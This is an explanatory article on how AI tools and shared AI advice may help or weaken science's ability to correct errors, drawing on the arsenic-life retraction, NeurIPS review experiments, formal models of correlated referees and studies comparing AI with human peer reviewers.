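# How AI affects science's ability to correct its own errors

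## How science corrects errors and where AI now takes part

Science corrects its errors when the scientific community detects mistaken claims and stops relying on them. A referee may spot a flaw in a manuscript, another laboratory may fail to repeat a result, a journal may retract a paper, or specialists may quietly stop building on a finding they no longer believe. This can work even when individual scientists are careless or stubborn, as long as others have the means and motive to object.

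Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a part in most of these processes, mainly through large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, write and, with tools, search and run code. Scientists use them to look for ideas, analyse data, summarise literatures and draft papers, and some referees use them to write reviews. An AI system can improve each of these judgements and still weaken the community that combines them, for instance by leading many judges to miss the same flaw. It can also improve the judgements and strengthen the community, since it can run checks that no human referee has time for. Researchers studying AI and scientific error correction need to find out which of the two happens and under what conditions.

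### From hypothesis to accepted opinion

A scientific claim usually starts as a hypothesis. Researchers collect and analyse data, write a paper and submit it to a journal or conference, where referees assess it. After publication, other scientists cite the paper and summarise it in review articles and textbooks. If all goes well, specialists come to take the claim for granted and teach it. People can catch an error at any of these stages, but they can also miss it. The error in the "arsenic life" paper, for example, got past several of them.

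In December 2010 the geobiologist Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake, a salty, arsenic-rich lake in California, could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element in all known life. They thought arsenic even went into its DNA. Chemists had grounds to doubt this without running an experiment. Phosphate links hold the DNA chain together, and each has an estimated half-life of 30 million years in water. Estimates for the equivalent arsenic link are as low as 0.06 seconds. A cell might conceivably protect such a fragile molecule, but the claim needed very good evidence.

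The bacteria grew in a medium with arsenate (the arsenic counterpart of phosphate) and no added phosphate, but failed to grow when the researchers added neither. The researchers inferred that the cells were living on arsenic. However, impurities in the reagents had left about 3 micromoles of phosphate per litre in the supposedly phosphate-free medium, and critics suspected that a microbe that needs little phosphate could grow on such traces. The failure to grow without arsenate is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because a team at the University of Miami later found that arsenate makes the common gut bacterium *E. coli* break down its own ribosomes, which releases enough phosphate for slow growth. According to one of the formal criticisms that *Science* later published, the researchers had also not purified the DNA sufficiently before testing it for arsenic.

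Refereeing was the next chance to catch these problems. All three referees praised the paper warmly, according to their reports, which *USA Today* obtained under freedom-of-information law. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University and a long-standing critic of the paper, argues in Times Higher Education's *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good* that the referees were not qualified to judge it.

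Publication then let scientists beyond the editors' chosen reviewers examine the claim. Criticism began at once, and six months later *Science* printed eight technical comments along with the authors' reply. In 2012 two papers reported failed attempts to replicate the findings. One group, led by the microbiologist Rosemary Redfield, looked for arsenic in the bacterium's DNA and found none. According to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, the two studies suggested that the microbe is merely very good at locking arsenic away inside the cell.

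A refuted claim can persist at the citation and summary stages. Web of Science lists 326 citations of the arsenic paper, including the eight critical comments. A reader who took that total as a measure of trust would be badly wrong, and a writer summarising the field had to open the citing papers to learn that the claim had failed.

Specialists never generally accepted the claim of arsenic-based life, but *Science* retracted the paper only in July 2025. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) recounts that the editors took the matter up after a *New York Times* reporter contacted them about the paper's lead author. In 2012 they had reserved retraction for manipulated data or for problems that authors raised themselves. They have since extended it to papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions. Most of the paper's authors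 objected. They stand by their data, say that they answered the contamination argument in 2011, and consider the disagreement an ordinary dispute over interpretation. The editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, told Retraction Watch that the journal has no plans to re-examine other papers that drew technical comments.

### What correction depends on

Several conditions allowed specialists to reject the claim of arsenic life. They judged it independently, so they did not repeat the referees' mistake. They could criticise it publicly, and the original researchers had to reply in print. They also had different expertise, so chemists considered the stability of bonds while microbiologists considered growth media and washing steps. New data mattered just as much. The argument over contamination could have continued indefinitely if the original researchers had not shared the strain and Redfield had not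 measured its DNA.

The remaining condition was less well met. Scientists cannot check everything they rely on, so outside their own speciality they judge work by signals such as the journal's name, the citation count or the author's reputation. These signals help only to the extent that they track quality. In this case, publication in a leading journal and a NASA press conference were both misleading signals.

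Philosophers and sociologists have long disagreed about which of these conditions contributes most to correcting errors. The American sociologist Robert Merton emphasised the norms of the profession, and described four in a 1942 essay: scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, treat findings as common property, put the advance of knowledge before private interest, and subject every claim to organised scepticism. He thought that scientists behave well largely because they answer to expert rivals who can check their work, not because they are unusually virtuous.

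Karl Popper started instead from the logical point that no number of favourable observations can prove a general law, but one sound counterexample can refute it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he therefore asked scientists to state their claims so that a test could show them false, and then to test them as severely as they could. He agreed with Merton that objectivity is a social product. In his view, a biased scientist does little harm if others are free to criticise the result.

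Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, thinks that freedom to criticise is not enough. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she argued that data support a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption seldom notice it. Able, honest critics who think alike can therefore keep missing the same problem. Longino argues that a community should have recognised places for criticism, change its beliefs in response, make its standards public, and spread intellectual authority widely enough for dissenting perspectives to count.

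An AI referee would fare differently under the three accounts. A system that tested every claim against the data would meet much of Popper's demand. Longino would first ask whether the system brings any assumptions that the field does not already hold. Merton's account raises the question of accountability, since a model has no reputation among peers to lose.

AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues what its designers or users intend. An institution can be aligned in a related sense if its procedures reward and transmit what the evidence supports. Having good members does not guarantee this. For example, by the end of 2012 the editors of *Science* had published both criticisms of a paper and failed attempts to replicate it, but their rules did not let them retract a paper for an honest error that its authors denied, so it stood for another thirteen years.

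### How consistent human referees are

AI should be compared with real human referees, not idealised ones. The best measurements of real referees come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that received 9,122 submissions in 2021. That year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, picked 10% of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, as they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Each committee had several reviewers and an area chair, who weighed their reports and recommended a decision, with a more senior chair above. Neither committee knew that the other existed.

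Of the 882 duplicated papers still under consideration when the first reviews went out, the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at their average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on about 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Peer review therefore produced only about a third less disagreement than random selection would have.

One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with only 99 in common, so a paper accepted by one committee had about an even chance of being rejected by the other. They agreed least on which papers to pick for special presentation. One chose 29 and the other 25, with three in common. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so split votes don't explain all of the disagreement.

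The conference's growth does not seem to be the cause of the disagreement. NeurIPS ran the same kind of test in 2014, when it was less than a fifth of the size, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports disagreement on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

Two committees can disagree about a paper without either making an error. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other side's reviews, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline, one that could have gone either way. Only 7% conceded that the other committee had been right. Some authors also argued harder for whichever copy had the better scores, which may have skewed the result. In some cases, one committee found a wrong proof or a faulty method that the other missed. These cases bear most directly on error correction, but the experiment was not designed to count them.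 It also could not detect flaws that both committees missed, and reviewers can agree on a flawed paper, as the three referees of the arsenic paper did.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the same reviews into individual criticisms. It estimates that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that the whole pool of eligible reviewers would eventually raise. The other committee also made only 34.3% of one committee's criticisms. Of the concrete criticisms, those that a reader can check against the paper, 18.2% were plainly wrong. An LLM judged this from the final version of each paper, so it will have marked some criticisms as wrong that were fair when the reviewer made them, because the authors had since fixed the problem.

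These numbers leave much room for AI to help. Referees' objections overlap so little that each extra referee gives a conference mostly new ones, but that benefit shrinks if the referees all rely on the same AI assistant.

### Where AI takes part today

The broadest evidence on current use comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. It found that nearly half of them use some form of AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

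A growing backlog of untested hypotheses matters for error correction because they have not yet been checked against new data. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

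These are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruitment through online panels may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, said in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the survey did not examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Most respondents thought AI was broadening research agendas, yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If both are right, scientists may be drawing on more fields while taking fewer risks, which would be a mixed result for variety of approach.

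Usage logs show more exactly which stages AI has reached. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, so AI is now involved in the stages where scientists summarise and cite one another. Scientists also use it at the start of the research process. OpenAI's summary of the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, and those exploring a new direction often asked it to propose what to investigate. On average they followed up on its output, for example by asking for a check or a revision, after about one request in three. That is a poor measure of how carefully they verified the output, since a scientist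 can check an answer without sending another message. All the scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they are hardly typical of their profession.

AI helps some stages of research more than others. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *AI in Science* (2026), an economic analysis with the same title as the Google study, finds strong aids for design, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, but subtler gains in generating questions. It treats human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse. If AI speeds up making claims more than testing them, referees and others who test claims will face a growing backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a set of interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders and policymakers, and lists how to sustain peer review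 among the others. Some referees already use AI to ease their workload, and it now writes a measurable share of the reviews at large machine-learning conferences.

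## What formal models predict about shared AI advice

When referees all use the same AI system, the value of adding another referee depends on how similar their errors become. In the simplest case, where an editor averages several scores, a short calculation gives this value. Other models are closer to research itself. In these, one AI system advises everyone as they compete for the best projects, learn from one another's experiments, or search for a good method.

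### Averaging referees who make similar errors

Suppose n referees each score a paper, and each score is the paper's true quality plus an error. Each referee's errors average zero over many papers and have variance (average squared size) s². Any two referees' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two referees always make the same error.

The error in the average score is the sum of the n errors divided by n. To get the variance of the sum, add the n variances, which come to n × s², and then add r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one referee with another. Dividing by n² gives:

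variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If r is 0, this is s²/n, and each new referee helps. If r is 1, it is s², and a hundred referees are no better than one. A panel of m independent referees would have variance s²/m, so setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent referees the panel is worth:

effective number of referees = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Statisticians know this as Kish's effective sample size. As n grows it approaches 1/r and never passes it.

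If four human referees give scores with variance 1 and correlation 0.1, their average has variance 0.325, which makes them equivalent to about 3.1 independent referees. Four AI referees might be individually better, with variance 0.5, but have correlation 0.6. Their average then has variance 0.35, slightly worse than the humans', because they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent AI referees. Adding more AI referees can't bring the variance below 0.30, while adding a fifth human brings the human panel's variance down to 0.28. An editor who tested referees one at a time would miss this, because a single AI referee's score has lower variance than a single human's, and even than the average of two humans' scores.

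Studies of AI judges have found correlations of about this size. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes on tests of language understanding.

A mixed panel does best in this example. The average of two human referees has variance 0.55 and the average of two AI referees has variance 0.40. If human errors are unrelated to AI errors, the average of all four has variance (0.55 + 0.40)/4, or about 0.24.

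Most of the benefit depends on that last assumption. If each human's error has correlation q with each AI referee's error, the variance of the mixed panel rises by about 0.35q. At q = 0.25 the panel is no better than four humans, and above about 0.32 it is worse than four AI referees. If the humans drafted their reports with the same model, q would rise, and their errors would also become more correlated with each other. Even humans who don't use AI may share errors with it, because language models learn from the literature that those humans read. The calculation quantifies Longino's worry about background assumptions.

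The formula leaves out any bias that all the referees share, such as a fondness for fashionable topics, and averaging doesn't remove it. Editors also don't simply average reviews, since one referee who finds a fatal flaw should outweigh three who miss it. But correlation between referees matters at least as much for catching such flaws. If each of four referees misses a certain kind of flaw half the time, all four will miss it one time in sixteen if their misses are independent, and half the time if they always miss the same ones.

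### When a better algorithm leaves its users worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why people might rely on shared judgement despite the harm it can do. The paper concerns two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants, but the mathematics applies equally well to two funding agencies choosing projects.

Each agency wants the best project but can only rank the projects with some error. It can use its own panel, whose errors are independent of the other agency's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both agencies the same ranking. The agencies then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked project on its list that is still available.

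A small example using one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use shows what can go wrong. Three projects are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each agency's own panel puts the best project first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the expected value of the project an agency ends up with.

| This agency uses | Other agency uses its own panel | Other agency uses the algorithm |
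|---|---|---|
| Its own panel | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each agency gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each gets if both use their own panels.

Two things cause the loss. When the agencies share a ranking, the one that chooses second has to take the next project on the same list, so it passes over a good project that the algorithm wrongly placed last. An independent panel might have chosen that project. The second agency also does worse when its rival chooses more accurately, because the best project is more often already taken.

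Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The party that chooses second must also do better when the first chooser is less accurate. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both parties will rationally adopt, even though both would do better if neither used it.

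The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the human evaluators and improves it until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluators. With its own evaluators, the firm would do better against a rival that also used human evaluators, since they are now less accurate than the algorithm. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly better still, even though adopting it is then strictly the better choice for each firm.

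The damage may be small, however. In the example above, the loss is about half a percent, and it occurs only when the algorithm ranks the best project first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, the algorithm's accuracy outweighs the lost independence, and both agencies gain from sharing it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the loss is about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, they find that a firm's expected value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. But they can also construct cases in which sharing turns a positive total into a negative one, so their theorem puts no general limit on the harm.

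Independent rankings are not always better than shared ones. One standard model builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time from those left. In this model, the second chooser does equally well with a shared ranking or an equally accurate independent one. With another kind of error and 15 candidates, sharing a ranking is better than using an equally accurate independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture, in which many people rely on the same system, poses no grave risk there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

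The theorem therefore shows that a tool can improve each decision without improving the decisions as a group, but it does not show that the loss is usually large. In publishing, a rejected paper gets a second look when its author submits it elsewhere. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that human committees differ enough to make resubmission worthwhile. If the next journal used the same AI system as the last, an author whose good paper had been misjudged would have less reason to try again.

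### When less communication helps

Both models so far are about judging existing work. Scientists also decide which evidence to collect next, and if they agree too soon, they may stop collecting the data that would have changed their minds. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, illustrates this danger with the example of four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who are choosing between an old treatment they understand well and a new one.

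A, B, C and D initially put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. C and D therefore try it, while A and B stay with the old one. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D each get a misleading result, one that has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four have seen both results, even D's estimate has dropped from 0.66 to 0.46, so nobody tries the new treatment again. Results from the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. The probability that C and D both get misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

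If D had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to 0.56. She would have run another experiment, giving the group another chance to find out the truth.

Zollman then simulated larger groups under different patterns of communication, with 10,000 runs for each. In the sparsest pattern, researchers sit in a circle and see only their two neighbours' results, while in the densest, everyone sees everyone's results. The circle was more likely to settle on the better treatment, but it took much longer. He also tested every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few people, and the others continue to experiment.

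A single AI system that summarised each new result for a whole field would connect its members much as the densest network in Zollman's model does. It would also give everyone the same interpretation of each result, whereas Zollman's researchers share only the results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the effect holds only in a narrow part of that range. Zollman had made the problem very hard, with success rates of 0.500 for the old treatment and 0.501 for the new one. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials a round, raising the better rate to 0.51 cut the circle's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 0.525 and above it had none. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the circle always succeeded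 but needed 1,977 rounds on average. The fully connected network succeeded 99.12% of the time and needed an average of 20 rounds.

Sparse communication therefore helps when there are few researchers, each round produces little data, and the theories are almost equally good. Otherwise it mostly wastes time. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in these simulations, but they found better remedies than limiting what scientists share. Researchers can be slower to abandon a theory, explore options that look worse, or demand more data before they settle a question. All of these protect the group while letting everyone see all the results.

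Despite their criticism, they found that transient diversity mattered in all the models they discuss. Transient diversity is variety of approach that lasts long enough for a community to compare alternatives before it settles on one. The effect of communication is less consistent. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changes several of Zollman's assumptions, including how scientists assess rival theories, and finds that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context.

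Zollman now puts similar limits on the result in his survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025). He accepts that diversity brings little benefit on easy problems, which individuals tend to solve anyway, and that maintaining diversity can delay consensus and sometimes polarise a community. He also reports that when people in experiments searched together for the best of many options, limiting what they knew of each other's results sometimes helped the group.

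On this evidence, a shared AI summary should do little harm in a large field with plentiful data. It is more of a concern in small fields with noisy experiments and closely matched rival theories, which is also where a busy scientist would most want a summary.

### Searching for a good method with AI advice

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) model researchers who have an AI adviser and about a million options, whereas Zollman's model has two options and no AI. The three wanted to test a concern that Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett raised in 2024, that scientists who adopt the same AI tools may believe they are exploring widely while converging on the few approaches that suit the tools.

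The model is an NK landscape, which comes from biology. A research strategy consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on K of the others. The strategy's "fitness" is the average value of its decisions. If K is 0, a team can reach the best strategy by improving each decision separately. As K rises, this becomes less likely to work because each decision affects the value of more of the others.

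Suppose a team that studies cells must choose between an old and a new stain, old and new image-analysis software, and few and many samples. N is 3 because there are three decisions, and K is 1 because the value of each choice depends on one other: the stain's value depends on the software, and the values of the software and of extra samples each depend on the stain. These made-up values are for a team that has already chosen many samples.

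| Stain | Software | Value of stain | Value of software | Value of samples | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Old | New | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| New | Old | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| New | New | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A team using the old stain and the old software would do worse if it changed either one alone, but changing both would give it the best possible strategy. If the team changes only one thing at a time, it is stuck at what is called a local optimum.

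The same table shows that good advice can fail. Suppose an AI system can advise only on software, and it recommends the software of the most successful team, which uses the new stain. Following this advice would cut the fitness of a team with the old stain from 0.60 to 0.33.

In the full simulation, 100 research teams each face 20 decisions. The AI can advise on ten "computational" decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to design an animal study. In the main runs, each decision depends on nine others. Every team starts with a random strategy and has the expertise to change a random set of decisions on its own, usually ten of the 20.

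In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking at the teams it is linked to and copying the best one's whole strategy. Otherwise it either asks the AI or changes one randomly chosen decision within its own expertise. Either action takes up the round, and the team keeps the change only if its fitness improves. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often the teams asked the AI, from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the rounds not spent on copying. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the results with those from otherwise identical communities without AI.

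The first AI system tested gives everyone the same advice, which is to adopt the ten computational decisions of the team that is currently doing best. This is good advice if those decisions work equally well in any laboratory, but poor advice if they work only alongside the leading team's other choices.

Modularity measures which of these is closer to the truth. It is the share of dependencies that fall within one half of the problem, computational or non-computational, counting each decision as depending on itself. At a modularity of 1, the two halves are separate problems. At 0.8, an average of two of the ten influences on a decision's value come from the other half, and at 0.7 the average is three.

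Uniform advice helped when modularity was at least 0.8, most reliably when teams used it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or below, it brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use left the community worse off than it would have been without AI. The change from help to harm is surprisingly abrupt, since a difference of only one influence in ten separates the two.

Diversity fell throughout, by 25% on average. The researchers measured it as the average number of decisions on which two teams differed, summed over the whole run. It fell most at high modularity, where the AI helped most, because the teams were converging on better strategies. At low modularity diversity fell less, but fitness stagnated or declined. A loss of diversity is therefore poor evidence of harm by itself, because the community may have converged on something good.

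The harm arises in two ways. The first is early convergence, as in Zollman's model. The AI spreads the best computational choices found so far, so everyone improves quickly but then settles on the same local optimum before anyone has found a better one. This explains why the benefits shrink with heavier AI use even on highly modular problems.

The other is that teams waste rounds. When the two halves of the problem depend on each other, most teams find that the leading team's choices don't suit them and reject the advice. They lose nothing directly, but they could have spent the round trying something of their own. Over many rounds the community explores less, so teams also have fewer good strategies to copy from each other.

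The AI's long-term effect was worse for more capable communities. When teams could change only five decisions themselves, the AI filled gaps in their expertise, and small gains remained at the end. Teams that could change 15 were already exploring most of the problem well, and their early gains often turned into losses. In both cases the AI looked helpful during the first tenth of the simulation, so anyone relying on a trial that short would have recommended it to both communities.

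### Randomized and personalized advice

Fazelpour and colleagues first tried to avoid these problems by randomizing the AI's advice. Instead of always recommending the leading team's choices, the AI picks a team at random from the top tenth and recommends that team's computational decisions. When the problem split perfectly into two, this preserved the benefits even under heavy use. On entangled problems it was as unhelpful as uniform advice, since a team with the old stain gains nothing from a choice of several programs that all need the new stain. Randomization also reduced diversity in every condition.

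Personalized advice worked much better. In this version, the AI evaluates a team's whole strategy and recommends the one computational change that would improve it most. Communities that received this advice made substantial gains even where uniform advice was useless or harmful. When they used the AI infrequently, they stayed as diverse as communities without AI, or slightly more diverse, because the AI sent different teams in different directions.

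The personalized system also makes smaller changes than the uniform one, altering a single decision instead of replacing ten at once. So the researchers built a third system that copies all ten computational decisions from another team, but picks the team whose choices would work best for the one asking. It also did far better than uniform advice, which is good evidence that the advantage comes from fitting the advice to the team and not just from making smaller changes.

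On perfectly modular problems, randomized advice slightly outperformed personalized advice. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, a team that always takes the best next step ends up with a solution that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall. Second, when the two halves of a problem are independent, the team learns nothing about the other half by working on the computational half, where the AI is already strong.

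Further runs supported both explanations. An AI that could recommend the best pair of changes did better than one limited to single changes. The gains also rose markedly when three-quarters of each team's expertise was in the half the AI could not reach. So part of the benefit depended on people shifting their effort to what the AI did not cover, which changing the AI alone would not achieve.

These results favour personalization partly because the simulation gives the personalized AI every detail of a team's strategy and the exact effect of each change it considers. The researchers tested a version that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse, but it still usually had the right answer. Real laboratories rely on habits and skills that nobody has written down, and an AI system without information about them may give every laboratory much the same advice, even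 if it sounds personalized. The researchers also warn that real personalization could reinforce what scientists already believe. Their simulation cannot show this because its teams have no beliefs.

### What the models leave out

That omission matters a great deal for error correction. In the NK simulation, every team knows exactly how good its strategy is and can tell at once whether a change would improve it. No team adopts bad advice or defends a false result, so AI can do harm only by wasting time or narrowing the search. Real scientists often ask for help when they can't judge the answer, and a flawed method may go undetected for years. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore expect unsuitable advice to do much more harm in practice than in their simulation.

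Other simplifications could make AI look worse than it is. The uniform adviser only repeats what some team is already doing, so it can never make a discovery. It also can't check anyone's work, and the teams wouldn't need it to, because they make no mistakes about their own results. A model of AI as a referee would need people who can make mistakes and an AI that catches some of their mistakes.

The people in Zollman's model can be wrong, but they always report their results honestly and interpret them correctly. Rosenstock and colleagues say such models provide "how-potentially" stories, which identify something that might happen in real communities and is worth looking for. They think an effect deserves more attention if it persists when the model is changed, or if there is reason to believe that the conditions it needs exist in the real world. By that standard, the need for some transient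 diversity is better supported than the exact point at which uniform AI advice becomes harmful. Applying the 0.8 threshold to a real field would first require measuring how separable the field's problems are, and Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that drawing such boundaries is complex and often contested. A field can also change its modularity by standardising its methods, so the threshold would not stay fixed.

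The simulations suggest that gains from shared advice should come early, may fade, and should be larger where researchers lack expertise. Testing this would mean following whole fields for years. The averaging formula is much easier to test because it needs only each referee's accuracy and the correlation between their errors, which researchers can measure by giving the same papers to humans and AI systems.

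## Experiments comparing AI and human referees

Most experiments on AI referees compare a person's review of a paper with an AI system's review of the same paper to see which is better. Two that appeared in October 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they defined "better" differently. Other researchers have compared large sets of AI reviews with one another, which gives a closer but still indirect measure of how strongly AI referees' errors are correlated.

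### AI reviews against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favourable result for AI. Both authors work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which developed rapidPeer, a service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose a reviewer from another university. The service pays the reviewer well and asks for at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments on the whole paper. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review high or very high, so the AI was probably compared with better human reviews than most journals provide.

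The experiment covered all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews because ten papers had two each. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the anonymised paper and the instructions the human reviewers had followed, and it had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it received a prompt written for an AI system and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

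AI models can favour text by other AI models, so King and Worthington chose a judge from a rival company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It first listed which of seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, applied to each paper, and then ranked the human and AI reviews overall and in each area that applied. Dolan explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) that, as a further precaution, GPT-5.5 made every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times.

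The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. One figure in the paper seems to show 134 wins. Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which review was which, and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. With only 30 judgements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 95%, but even the low end is a clear majority.

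The result held up in several checks. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, in case GPT-5.5 was responding to style alone. In another check, they compared only reviews of similar length. The AI kept its advantage both times (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). GPT-5.5 had based its overall rankings on the reviews alone, so the researchers later gave it the full manuscripts as well. It still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

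King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, counting a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. In the matched condition, claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the AI reviews and 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. The human rate is close to the 18.2% that Liu and colleagues estimated for checkable criticisms at NeurIPS, although the two studies counted errors differently. King and Worthington found no fabricated sources in the AI reviews.

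This is good evidence that the AI's criticisms were more often right. It is much weaker evidence about how many flaws the AI missed, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these papers. GPT-5.5 had the manuscripts, but it could mark a review down for missing a flaw only if it found the flaw itself, so it could not reveal any blind spots it shared with the AI reviewer. Using a judge from another company protects less against shared blind spots than against favouritism, since both models learn from much the same literature. The editors could not identify missed flaws either, because they had not read the manuscripts.

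Other researchers objected to the choice of papers and judges, and *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects their main criticisms. Almost all the papers were quantitative. An LLM chose the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against dimensions that people had chosen. The editors may have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects. Erz, a sociologist, is nevertheless convinced that LLMs review papers very well, and uses them on his own drafts.

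King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, how editors' decisions would change, or what would happen collectively if journals switched to AI reviewing. The collective consequences matter most for error correction, and this design could not have revealed them. Because each paper received only one AI review in each condition, the experiment also can't show how much a second AI referee would add to the first. King and Worthington say more evidence is needed to extend the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclosed that they help run rapidPeer, but the result hardly favors a service that sells human reviews.

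### Planting errors to see who finds them

In a planted-error test, researchers add a known flaw to a paper, such as a statistical test that doesn't suit the data, and count how many referees find it. This lets them test referees without a list of all the paper's errors. They only have to judge whether each review mentions the flaw, not whether the review is good overall. A complete test also needs unaltered copies of the papers, because otherwise a referee who complains about the statistics in every paper would seem to catch every statistical error.

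Medical journals began testing human referees this way in the 1990s. In a 2008 trial by Sara Schroter and colleagues, reviewers for the *BMJ* found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors in the first paper they received. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), an early study of AI refereeing, cites several such experiments and concludes that flawed papers frequently get past human referees.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested how well four current models, two proprietary and two with openly available weights, could find flaws in papers. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. All the articles came out in 2026, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them in training. The worst model found 17.0% of the flaws and the best found 60.5%.

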